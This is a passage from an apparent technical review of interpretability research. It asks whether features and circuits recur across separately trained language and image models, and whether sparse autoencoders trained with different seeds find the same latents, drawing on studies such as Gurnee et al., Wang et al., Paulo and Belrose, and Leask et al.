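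Liu and Deng's experiments suggest that the problem extends beyond toy examples. In two language models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, they picked latents whose weights predicted a strong effect on a particular output token. They paired each with another latent from the same layer that was active at the same position in the same prompt and had a direction of the same length. Removing the picked latents changed the token's logit by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer and model, while removing the paired latents changed it by a median of 0.02 to 0.13.

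This comparison favours the first kind, because Liu and Deng measured the change on the token they had predicted for that kind. The paired latents also came from one model and may not be active together on other prompts. Still, the comparison shows that we can learn little about a latent's effect from when it is active.

A and B have the same feature if a feature is just a property of the input that the network represents, but not if it also includes what the network does with that property. Liu and Deng treat a latent as a pair, with encoder weights that read from the network and a decoder direction that writes to it. A catalogue could similarly describe what a feature responds to separately from what it does. A correlation match would then be enough to carry over the first description, but researchers would need a causal test in the new network before relying on the second.

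## Which features recur across separately trained networks, and why?

Most searches for recurring features compare networks that have the same design and training data but different random seeds. This is the easiest case, so a feature that doesn't recur here is unlikely to recur between networks that differ more. The reported share of features that recur ranges from about 1% of neurons to more than half of SAE latents, largely because researchers compared different things and set different thresholds.

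### Image networks

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained a slightly modified AlexNet to classify images four times, each from a different seed. The four networks were almost equally accurate. They ran the networks on the same ImageNet pictures and correlated each neuron with every neuron in the same layer of another network.

In the first layer, the best-matched neurons had correlations near 1 and the worst-matched near 0.3. Li and colleagues concluded that the networks share a core set of features, but that some features form in one network and not in another. On average, the matches were best in the first layer and worst in the fourth.

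Some features that seem to be missing may be there in another form. Suppose one network uses six neurons to represent faces and another represents them equally well with five. One-to-one matching then pairs the sixth neuron with an almost unrelated one. Li and colleagues found that groups of neurons in two networks often cover the same space even though the individual neurons differ. If a feature is a direction, two networks can share it even if it lines up with a single neuron in only one of them.

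In 2020, Olah and colleagues presented less systematic evidence from more varied networks. They found curve detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1 and residual networks, and in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. They also found high-low frequency detectors, which respond to a boundary between a finely textured area and a smooth one, such as the edge of an object against a blurred background. Both are simple features from early layers, and nobody had counted what share of a network's features recurred.

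### Neurons in language models

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, did count. They took five versions of GPT-2 medium, trained from different seeds on the same data, and ran them on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one model, they looked for the most correlated neuron in each of the other four. They then repeated the search with random mixtures of neurons in place of the real ones, to see how high the best correlation would be if individual neurons had no special role. The difference is the excess correlation:

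average over the four models of (best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a random mixture)

Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons, about 1.3%, had an excess correlation above 0.5. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and higher, at 4.16%, in GPT-2 small. The threshold is stricter than it looks because it is added to the correlation that random mixtures reach. If that baseline is 0.2, a neuron needs an average correlation above 0.7 with its real partners. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose the threshold.

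The neurons above the line usually had a clear interpretation, and most of them belonged to a few families:

| Family | What activates the neuron |
|---|---|
| Unigram | one particular word or part of a word |
| Alphabet | a single letter, and more weakly tokens that start with it |
| Previous token | a property of the token before, such as a comma |
| Position | how far into the text the token is |
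| Syntax | negation, plurals, verb forms |
| Semantic | a topic or context, such as medical text or places in Canada |

Gurnee and colleagues found alphabet neurons for 18 of the 26 letters. Many neurons had near duplicates in the same model, including 105 that respond to the marker at the start of a text, so there are fewer distinct recurring features than recurring neurons. A neuron that recurred in one of the other models usually recurred in all of them. For neurons above the threshold, the best correlation was on average only about 0.1 higher in the most similar model than in the least similar one.

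Some neurons in the later layers make a group of tokens more likely, for example the years from 1700 to 2050, and others make such a group less likely. In all five models, the first kind becomes more common after about the halfway point, and the second kind outnumbers it near the end. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same pattern, so the overall arrangement recurs in larger models even though few individual neurons have a close match.

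*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) tracks universal neurons, those that recur across separately trained networks, through the training of five GPT-2 models. They appear early and become more numerous, especially in the deeper layers, and over 80% are still universal at the next checkpoint. Removing them makes the model's predictions significantly worse. Those in the first layer have a disproportionate effect, which would make sense if they carry basic information about the current token that later layers depend on.

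### Latents in Pythia and Mamba

Wang and colleagues changed the architecture as well as the seed. They compared two small models, the transformer Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M. Transformers use attention heads to move information from one token to another. Mamba has no attention heads and instead processes text from left to right, updating a running state at each token. Both models were trained on the same collection of text, the Pile, and use the same tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens.

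Wang and colleagues searched all 24 layers of Mamba for each Pythia latent's best match, which gave them about 590,000 candidates. The average correlations, together with those for their two reference comparisons within Pythia, were as follows:

| Where they looked for the match | Small models | Models with 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Second SAE on the same Pythia model | 0.806 | 0.878 |
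| Pythia from another training run | 0.725 | 0.847 |
| Mamba | 0.681 | 0.792 |

For the small models, a random SAE would average above 0.196 less than 1% of the time, so chance explains little of the similarity. A second SAE trained on the same model averages 0.806, where 1 is a perfect match. Using a model from another training run lowers that average by 0.081, and switching to Mamba lowers it by another 0.044. By this measure, changing the architecture reduces similarity less than retraining the SAE does.

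The averages are higher for the larger models. For these models, another training run lowers the average by only 0.031, but switching to Mamba lowers it by 0.055, slightly more than for the smaller models. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the effect of architecture shows no sign of disappearing as models grow.

More than 55% of Pythia's latents had a match in Mamba above 0.7, and more than 25% had one above 0.95. For over 60% of them, the best match in Mamba was within 0.05 of the best match in the other Pythia model. Matching was weaker with RWKV, a third design that combines ideas from transformers and older networks. The average was 0.61 from Pythia to RWKV and 0.49 in the other direction.

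Ratings by GPT-4o, a language model, confirmed that simple latents tend to match best. Most latents with a best correlation below about 0.2 had no clear interpretation. Because complex features score lower, a poor match doesn't show that Mamba lacks the feature. Wang and colleagues couldn't identify any feature that belonged to only one architecture.

### The induction circuit

Wang and colleagues also compared a circuit across the two kinds of model. If token B follows token A in a text and A appears again later, both kinds tend to predict B. Transformers do this with an induction circuit. One attention head copies information about A to the position of B. When A appears again, a second head uses that information to attend to B's position and raises B's score.

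Wang and colleagues used path patching to find the counterpart in Mamba. They ran the model on a text with the pattern A B … A, then again with another token in place of B. They inserted activations from the second run into one path of the first and measured how much B's score fell. The running state in layer 17, just before the second A, had the largest effect.

Wang and colleagues next traced how the information gets into that state. The convolution in layer 17 mixes each token with the few tokens before it. It combines A and B, but the result enters the state at the token after B, a delay they call "off by one". They don't know why Mamba doesn't store the pair at B itself, which it could do in principle, but they saw the same delay in an early look at a different task.

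A catalogue entry for this circuit would also apply to Mamba if it described the model as storing B with the token before it and retrieving B when that token returns. It would not apply if it specified attention heads or gave the position of B as the place to look. Wang and colleagues established the resemblance by tracing the circuit and did not measure how similar the two versions are.

### Larger models from the same family

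*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) tests whether features have similar positions relative to each other in different models, even if the features are not identical. The main experiments included models with up to 9 billion parameters.

They first paired each latent with its most correlated partner in the other model. They then discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces and similar tokens, pairs with no shared keyword among their top five tokens, and pairs in which several latents had the same partner. This usually left about 20% of the pairs. They compared the directions of the remaining latents using SVCCA, a similarity score based on canonical correlation that rotations don't affect.

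For two middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, the score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for randomly paired latents. For a late layer of two 8-billion-parameter Llama models, only 7% of the pairs survived, and the score was 0.3. A second measure, which compares the distances between features, was 0.195 for the two Gemma models, so the distances agree much less well.

Some topics matched better than others. In the two smallest Pythia models, 24 latents for emotions scored 0.83, compared with 0.15 for random pairings of the same latents. Latents for countries also matched well in Pythia, but between two generations of Gemma they scored 0.39, which random pairing could plausibly produce. These scores cover only the pairs that passed the filters, which select pairs that are likely to match, so a score of 0.70 doesn't mean that the models share 70% of their features.

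### Why the shares differ so much

| Study | What it compared | What counted as a match | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and colleagues | neurons, different seeds | excess correlation above 0.5 | 1.3% to 4.2% |
| Wang and colleagues | latents, Pythia and Mamba | correlation above 0.7 | over 55% |
| Wang and colleagues | latents, Pythia and Mamba | correlation above 0.95 | over 25% |
| Lan and colleagues | latents, models of one family | passing all the filters | 7% to 30% |

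The choice of unit, neurons or latents, makes the largest difference. Wang and colleagues compared both for the same two models, and fewer than 15% of the neurons had a best correlation above 0.4. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things can only match a neuron with the same mixture, and there is little reason for two training runs to mix features in the same way. The 1.3% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many features recur.

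The criteria also select different latents. Latents for punctuation are among the best matches in Wang and colleagues' study, but Lan and colleagues discard them. Their figure of about 20% is the share of pairs they considered worth comparing, and many of the discarded latents may well recur.

Similar training data raises the shares by an unknown amount. The first two studies compared models trained on the same text. Wang and colleagues repeated their analysis on program code and ordinary web pages, but they still used the language models trained on the Pile. The 55% figure is therefore weak evidence about models whose developers collected their data separately.

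All three studies also used models that share a tokenizer, which probably matters most for the simplest features. The word "on" can be four different tokens, depending on capitalisation and whether a space comes before it, and some neurons respond to only one or a few of the four. A model that divides text differently couldn't have exactly the same neurons.

### Copied weights and copied answers

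Two released models can share a feature because one of them inherited it. Developers often fine-tune an existing model, which means they continue training from its weights instead of from random numbers. They also train models on the output of other models, which is called distillation. DeepSeek combined the two methods in its distilled R1 models of January 2025, fine-tuning Llama and Qwen models on text that R1 generated.

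Fine-tuning is the closest equivalent to static linking in neural networks. The new model starts with the old model's neurons, in the same order and with the same internal rotation, so a direction from the old model may still represent the same feature in the new one. Rare features should also remain unless further training overwrites them. Distillation is more selective because the new model learns only from the old model's answers. If the old model has a feature for Icelandic grammar but none of the training text involves Icelandic, the new model cannot learn that feature.

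The networks studied by Li, Gurnee, Wang and their colleagues all started from random weights, so copying can't explain those results. Copying could explain some of Lan and colleagues' results, because Google trained both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B to imitate the predictions of a larger model. The similarity between these two models is therefore weak evidence that independent training leads to the same features.

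A catalogue of features can be useful whether the features recur through copying or convergence. One toolchain accounted for most of the IoT malware that Akabane and Okamoto examined, and a few base models could similarly account for many of the models in use. But the catalogue would work on a new base model trained from scratch only if the same features formed again independently.

### Shared data and shared design

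The simplest explanation for why features recur without copying is that networks learn whatever helps them predict their training data, and the same features help any two networks trained on the same data. A rare feature should then recur if the shared data contains enough examples of it, but be missing from a network whose developer left those examples out.

This explanation fits the evidence from language models, but so do most of the others, because nearly all the comparisons used shared training data. Olah and colleagues' networks trained on places are an exception, but photographs of places and of objects both contain curves, so even a strict version of the data explanation predicts curve detectors in networks trained on either.

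Some recurring features depend more on the network's design than on its training data. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in GPT-2 small and medium that make the model's predictions less certain without much changing which tokens rank highest. These neurons act through a step that rescales the activations before the output. Other neurons switch attention heads off by directing their attention to the start of the text. This second kind would serve no purpose in a network without attention heads, however similar its training data.

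### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) argues that networks trained with different goals and on different data, even different kinds of data, are converging to a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea of a true reality behind appearances.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes how they think this could work. The world consists of events, and photographs and texts are different ways of observing them. A network learns a vector for each event, and the product of two vectors reflects how much more often the events occur together than they would by chance:

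PMI(a, b) = log( P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) )

Suppose rain and umbrellas each appear in 1% of scenes and appear together in 0.5%. Their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log(0.005 / 0.0001) = log 50 ≈ 3.9, whereas two unrelated events would have a PMI of 0. If photographs and texts reflect the same frequencies, an image network and a language model should both represent rain and umbrellas as close together.

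Gröger and colleagues repeated the original test, using 1,024 images with matching text and 204 pairs of image and language models. Raw CKA scores rose with the language model's ability, but the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after they corrected for chance similarity. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for a measure that counts how many of an input's ten nearest neighbours two models share. Two unrelated models would share only about 1% (10/1,023) of these neighbours.

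The models didn't agree on distances even between neighbouring inputs. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge only to shared local neighbourhoods. This is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, because models with the same overall geometry must have the same neighbours, but not the reverse. The same pattern appeared with video models, though only the larger ones showed a clear trend.

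*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that CKA compares whole spaces and depends on distances, while neighbour counts compare small regions and ignore distances. The contrast between the two measures doesn't by itself show which of these differences matters. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that researchers disagree on what the representations are supposed to converge to.

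Two other replies are philosophical. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* accepts that models become aligned but rejects the Platonic account of why. It argues that reality, as Huh and colleagues define it, is a probability distribution over events. A distribution isn't a representation, so representations can't converge to it. This objection seems partly a matter of wording, because one could say instead that models converge to the best representation of that distribution.

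The other objection, which is harder to answer, comes from *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026). It argues that methods based on correlation can't solve what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose an internal state occurs when a network sees a horse and also when it sees a cow in the dark. The state could represent "horse" and misrepresent the cow, or it could represent "horse or cow in the dark". If a state in a second network occurs on the same pictures, the two states correlate perfectly, but we still don't know what either represents. Every entry in a catalogue labelled from correlations alone would have this problem.

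The Platonic hypothesis suggests that rare features should recur more as models improve, because a better model has to capture rarer events too. Wang and colleagues found higher averages for larger models, which is consistent with this, but the averages don't separate rare features from common ones. Gröger and colleagues' test can't settle it either, because it used only 1,024 pictures, and a feature present in one picture in 10,000 probably wouldn't appear in any of them.

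### When the data determines the features

Two networks that model the same reality could still divide it into different features. Identifiability theorems give conditions under which this can't happen. They assume that hidden variables generate the data, and show that under those conditions the data determines the variables, apart from unimportant changes such as their order and scale.

*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) formulates the Platonic hypothesis as the idea that hidden variables produce every image and text, and that networks learn to reverse this process. It notes that dictionary methods such as SAEs also assume that the hidden variables are sparse, meaning that few are active at a time.

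Sparsity helps different training runs find the same features, as a small example shows. Suppose each activation is a pair of numbers produced by two hidden features that are never active at once. Every activation then lies on one of two lines through the origin. A dictionary that rebuilds each activation from a single entry has to use those two directions, so two training runs must find the same ones. If both features vary all the time and the activations form a round cloud, any rotated pair of directions describes the cloud equally well, so different runs can settle on different pairs.

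Rare features are harder to identify because they are easily confused with other features that happen to occur in the same texts. Suppose a feature occurs in only two training texts, and there are 10,000 other features, each independently present in a tenth of all texts. On average, 10,000 × 0.1² = 100 of them will be present in both texts by chance, so the two texts aren't enough to tell which of the 101 features matters. If the feature occurred in ten texts, the expected number of other features present in all ten by chance would be one in a million.

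On this view, a feature should recur once the data contains enough varied examples of it. But the theorems only establish which solutions fit the data. They don't guarantee that training finds those solutions, and nobody knows how closely real text meets the theorems' conditions.

### Natural abstractions

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which explains recurring features by the structure of the world. Most details of a system have no noticeable effect on things far away, and a short summary can capture what does have an effect. A gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but predicting its effect on a distant piston requires little more than its temperature, pressure and volume. Wentworth expects many different kinds of mind, human or artificial, to learn such summaries because they are useful for many predictions.

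On this view, whether a feature recurs across networks depends less on how often it appears in the training data than on how much it helps to predict. Solar eclipses are rare, but a single fact about the positions of the sun and moon explains what observers see across a whole region. Networks trained on quite different texts should therefore all form a feature for eclipses, if each has enough data to learn it. They should not all form one for a particular website's page layout, even if that website makes up a large part of one network's training data.

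The best evidence for natural abstractions comes from outside machine learning. Gurnee and colleagues cite work in which some features of image networks also appeared in biological neural networks, which have a different design and didn't learn from ImageNet. But several of the neuron families they found, such as those for token position, represent the model's input format rather than the outside world, so natural abstractions could explain at most some of the recurring features.

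Features may recur across networks because they are common in the training data or because they are useful for prediction. One way to test this would be to train two models from scratch on text with different sources and subjects, then look for features that are common in one collection and rare in the other. If recurrence depends on frequency, most of these features should be missing from the model trained on the text where they are rare, but if it depends on usefulness, the broadly useful ones should still be there.

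### What the studies can show about rare features

Gurnee and colleagues' universal neurons are active less often than most neurons in the same layer, so a feature doesn't have to be common to recur. But their activations are rare only compared with those of other neurons, and even a feature that responds to one particular word may be active thousands of times in 100 million tokens.

Most of the samples are too small to compare much rarer features. A feature active on one token in a million would be active about 100 times in Gurnee and colleagues' sample and about once in Wang and colleagues'. Lan and colleagues used 10,000 to 30,000 tokens per comparison, so the expected count is 0.01 to 0.03. A correlation based on a single active token is almost meaningless, because one accidental overlap could make it look perfect.

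A larger sample wouldn't help with features that the SAEs never learned. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their SAEs capture only some of each model's features, and that the subtle and rare ones they miss may differ between models.

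## Does the same network yield the same features when it is analysed twice?

Two analyses of the same network usually produce partly different features. In most experiments, 30% to 94% of the latents in one SAE have a counterpart in a second SAE trained on the same activations from a different seed. This is a problem for a catalogue, because its entries should describe the network rather than one training run of an SAE. It also complicates comparisons between networks, since a latent can lack a match even when both networks have the feature it represents.

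### Matching two dictionaries

Two SAEs are easier to compare if they are trained on the same network. A direction then means the same thing in both dictionaries, so researchers can compare the directions themselves. They usually measure cosine similarity, which BSim also uses to compare functions. It is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. Most studies count two latents as the same feature if their similarity is at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees. Chance alone is very unlikely to produce such a match, because random directions are nearly perpendicular when there are many dimensions. In a layer with 768 dimensions, the similarity of two random directions is typically within about 0.04 of zero, and the best of 32,768 random candidates would almost never reach 0.2.

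In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. An SAE's latents come in no particular order, so they matched the two sets using the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They counted a latent as shared only if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. By this test, 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, the share was 30%.

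Similarities tended to be either high or low. More runs revealed some of the missing counterparts, but slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in each still had no match in any of the other eight.

Latents without a match, which Paulo and Belrose call orphans, can still have a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a written explanation of it predicted its activity well. The latent paired with it in the other SAE, with a similarity of 0.10, responded to characters inside longer words. A researcher who had trained only the second SAE would probably not have found a latent for the country names.

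### Why the shares differ

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found matches for 94% of latents when they compared SAEs of the same size on GPT-2 small. They compared only decoder directions, which is a weaker test than Paulo and Belrose's. They also used ReLU SAEs with a penalty on large activations. Paulo and Belrose mostly used TopK SAEs, which keep the k most active latents for each token and set the others to zero, but when they tested both types, the ReLU SAEs agreed more, even with a similar number of active latents.

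Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this for individual latents. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2, then calculated how often each latent reappeared:

p = (number of other SAEs with a match) / 95

They call a latent stable if p is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. They also repeated the comparison with other types of SAE:

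| Type of SAE | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

Variance explained is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. The ReLU SAE was the most stable but explained the least variance. JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each latent, explained as much variance as the largest TopK setting and was more stable, though it used more active latents. So better reconstruction doesn't always mean less stability.

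Raising k can make latents much less likely to recur across training runs. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three TopK SAEs on Pythia-70m for each of three values of k. At k = 64, 64% of latents had a match in both other runs. The share fell to 56% at k = 128 and 3% at k = 256, where most latents were hardly ever active.

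Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, ranked the types differently. They found that TopK and a close variant were the most consistent of seven types on Pythia-160M. Their measure, the average similarity after one-to-one matching, reached about 0.80 for TopK. It is not a share of matched latents, so it doesn't directly contradict the 42%. The ranking may differ because they tuned each type for consistency, and because many latents in their ReLU SAE were very rarely active, which lowered its average.

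Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why TopK SAEs could agree. Suppose that no two combinations of k latents produce the same activation. With enough different examples, only one dictionary then fits the data perfectly, apart from the order and scale of its latents. The theorem they use requires

k · C(F, k)²

examples, where F is the number of latents and C(F, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them. With 16 latents and 3 active at a time, this is 3 · 560² = 940,800. In a test with artificial data of this size, 50,000 examples were enough for an average similarity of 0.97 to the true features, so the requirement is stricter than necessary. But with 16,384 latents and 64 active, the number is about 10³⁶³, so the theorem guarantees nothing about a real SAE.

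Their artificial data also shows how dictionary size can reduce agreement. When an SAE had 160 latents for 80 true features, it recovered the features well, with a similarity of 0.95, but the similarity between two runs was only 0.77. Several latents could represent the same feature, and each run learned a different solution. With 80 latents for 800 features, two runs agreed even less (0.60), because the SAE had too few latents to represent every feature.

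Longer training makes features more stable, up to a point. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) show that SAEs can achieve good reconstruction before their features settle. They compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens, all on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. After 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to that of the 500-million-token SAE, but only 2% of the latents strictly matched. After 50 million, 29% did.

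### Splitting and absorption

Even if every seed gave the same latents, the latents would still depend on the size of the dictionary. Leask and colleagues conclude that SAEs do not find canonical units, meaning a set of features that is unique, complete and atomic (impossible to divide further).

One reason is feature splitting, in which a broad latent in a small SAE becomes several narrower ones in a larger SAE. In an earlier example, a small SAE had one latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, while a larger one had separate latents for base64 letters, digits and encoded ASCII text.

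Larger SAEs also contain latents that are new rather than split from old ones. An SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", but the closest latents in an SAE with 768 had a similarity of only about 0.3 to it. Leask and colleagues showed that the smaller SAE was incomplete by adding all the new latents to it, which reduced its reconstruction error by almost 10%.

The latents in a larger dictionary may not be atomic, though. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could use six latents, two of which would be active for a blue square. A larger SAE could use nine, one for each combination, so that only one would be active for a blue square. Training rewards few active latents, so it can favour "blue square" over "blue" and "square", although the combination adds no information.

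To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a first one with 49,152 latents. The second SAE split the latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, German, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. It explained only about 55% of the variance in the first SAE's decoder directions, so many latents may contain something this breakdown misses.

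Absorption is harder to notice than splitting. Suppose one latent responds to words that start with L and another to "lion". The "lion" direction can come to include the information that the word starts with L. This makes the general latent redundant for "lion", so it stops responding to that word but still responds to most others that start with L. Someone who labelled the general latent from the examples that activate it most wouldn't see the exception, and another SAE might have different exceptions. *A is for Absorption* (2024) reports that wider and sparser SAEs absorb more.

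Absorption probably isn't the main cause of seed dependence. Paulo and Belrose point out that absorption tends to increase with longer training and with fewer active latents, whereas both of these changes increase the agreement between seeds.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic about larger dictionaries in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a network's representations are sparse combinations of a fixed set of atomic features. From this they prove that, under certain conditions, a dictionary of limited size recovers the most common atomic features, and a larger one adds less common ones. A general feature may disappear when it splits, but it should return in a large enough dictionary.

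They illustrate the argument with a person who often sees a tree beside a sidewalk. A single word for both would be handy, but describing a tree on its own would then take two words, one of them meaning "no sidewalk". If the person also needs to describe trees and sidewalks separately, a word for each is more efficient.

This seems to conflict with the blue square example, but the two arguments treat sparsity differently. Peng and colleagues compare dictionaries that may all use the same number of active features, so a dictionary gains nothing by using fewer. Leask and colleagues trained their SAEs with a penalty on activity, which favours features that represent combinations. The choice of sparsity is therefore crucial, and nobody knows the right number of active features for a real network.

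In Peng and colleagues' experiments, about 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had matches at all five larger sizes, up to 131,072 latents. Some general features disappeared at medium sizes and returned at larger ones. SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. The experiments used two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers, so the results may not apply to the layers inside a language model that writes text.

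### Which latents are stable

Common features are generally more stable than rare ones. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs, the rarest group of latents, active at most 2.4 times in a million tokens, had an average similarity of 0.51 between runs, compared with 0.96 for the most common group. A rare feature that the network has may therefore be missing from a catalogue because the SAE doesn't find it reliably.

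Unstable latents also tend to have simpler meanings. Gerasimov and colleagues found the word "substring" in 39% of the automatic explanations for unstable latents, compared with 11% for stable ones. They also removed latents from the reconstruction, removing four times as many unstable as stable ones because unstable latents are rarely active. Removing the unstable latents still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. The damage was averaged over many tokens, so the averages could hide a large effect on a few.

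A clear explanation doesn't show that a latent is stable. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. Automatic explanations of the latents could still score well, but few latents recurred across seeds. A catalogue should therefore record how often each latent reappears as well as what it seems to mean.

Measuring this by training many SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict stability from a single run using six simple statistics, including how often a latent is active and how close its direction is to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Given one stable and one unstable latent, their classifier scored the stable one higher about 87% of the time. Frequency of activation alone achieved 61%, and closeness to neighbours alone achieved 82%.

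Latents in crowded regions recurred more often than isolated ones. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a crowded region seems to offer more alternative latents that an SAE could learn. The matched pairs were mostly active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, which suggests that new latents in these regions were not just matching neighbours of the originals by accident. The classifier worked nearly as well on larger Pythia models without retraining, but on GPT-2 small its statistics had to be rescaled first.

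Song and colleagues want researchers to report consistency routinely, because latents that change between training runs have to be labelled again each time. Paulo and Belrose see SAE features as a useful way of dividing up a network's activations, but not as a list of the features it "truly" uses. The stable latents matter most for a catalogue, and researchers can select them. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several SAEs, removed near duplicates and built a new SAE from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE.

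### Stable subspaces with unstable members

Sometimes two SAEs find the same set of dimensions but choose different directions within it. Suppose that one SAE has these four directions:

(1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0, 1)

and another has these:

½(1, 1, 1, 1), ½(1, 1, −1, −1), ½(1, −1, 1, −1), ½(1, −1, −1, 1)

Every direction in the first list has a cosine similarity of 0.5 or −0.5 with every direction in the second. At a threshold of 0.7, the SAEs would share no latents, although their directions span the same four-dimensional space.

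Gerasimov and colleagues think something like this explains many unstable latents. The main dimensions spanned by the unstable latents in one SAE also accounted for much of the unstable latents in the others. They tested the explanation on artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions, where 20 of the features lay in a single plane. SAEs found the other 80 features in nearly every run, but a latent for the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

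The evidence from the real network is weaker than this example suggests. The unstable latents' effective number of dimensions was 59% to 65% of the layer's total, compared with about 80% for stable latents. Even a random direction would have about 60% of its squared length inside a subspace that large. Gerasimov and colleagues also say they haven't shown that every unstable latent arises this way.

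It might also explain how their result fits with Lim and colleagues'. More than a handful of latents in a plane have to be fairly close together, but a subspace with hundreds of dimensions has room for many isolated directions.

A catalogue could treat a stable subspace as one entry. Researchers could then measure how much of an activation lies inside it, or remove that part and observe the effect. They couldn't give each direction its own meaning, since another SAE would have different directions. Trellix's script similarly marked functions as "golang" without identifying which Go function each one was. An entry for a four-dimensional subspace with a common theme would still be useful, but a researcher would learn very little from one with 450 dimensions.

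Some features may be inherently multidimensional. Leask and colleagues cite earlier work in which a group of GPT-2 latents represented the days of the week in a circle. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on an artificial circle and found that 4, 8 or 24 latents could divide it into arcs. A better library entry would describe the circle and the position on it, not the individual latents, because the number of arcs depends on the SAE. However, when the distance from the centre also varied, adding latents soon stopped helping.

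### Two causes of a failed match

If a feature from one network has no match in another, the second network may lack it, or the SAE may have failed to find it. Wang and colleagues' reference comparisons give a rough idea of how much each cause contributes. For small Pythia models from different training runs, the average correlation was 0.275 below a perfect match. When both SAEs were trained on the same model, it was still 0.194 below, about 70% of the first shortfall. The two effects may not add up exactly, but most of the apparent difference between the models could come from the SAEs.

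A missing match is therefore stronger evidence that the second network lacks a feature when the latent for that feature reappears more reliably across SAEs trained on the first network. Suppose the second network does have the feature and SAEs find it equally reliably there. If the latent reappears in 95% of the first network's SAEs, one SAE trained on the second network would miss it only 5% of the time. If the latent reappears in half of them, one SAE would miss it half the time, so a single miss means very little. Five independent SAEs would all miss it about 3% of the time (0.5⁵).

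Using the same seed can also make two dictionaries look more alike than they should. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a published collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. They suspect that the shared seed helped another group match features between adjacent layers. Researchers who compare two networks should therefore use different seeds for the SAEs.

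## Do networks solve the same task with the same circuit?

Networks often solve the same task in similar steps, but the parts that carry out those steps may differ between networks and can change while a single network is training. Whether two networks count as having the same circuit depends on how detailed the description of the circuit is.

Most circuits that researchers have compared consist of attention heads, which are parts of the network itself. Finding them doesn't require an SAE, so an SAE's random seed can't cause a failed match.

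### Induction heads

The best candidate for a recurring circuit is the induction circuit, in which two attention heads in different layers continue a sequence from earlier in the text. Suppose that the text so far is "blue lamp seven blue" and that each word is one token. The first head adds information about the previous token to each position:

| Position | Token | Added by the first head |
|---|---|---|
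| 1 | blue | nothing |
| 2 | lamp | previous token: blue |
| 3 | seven | previous token: lamp |
| 4 | blue | previous token: seven |

An attention head compares a list of numbers from the current position, called the query, with a list from each earlier position, called a key. It attends most to the position whose key best fits the query. At position 4, the second head's query represents the current token, "blue", while its keys represent the information that the first head added. Only the key at position 2 fits, so the head attends there, copies the token "lamp" and raises that token's score. If "lamp" comes next, the same steps lead to position 3, and the model predicts "seven".

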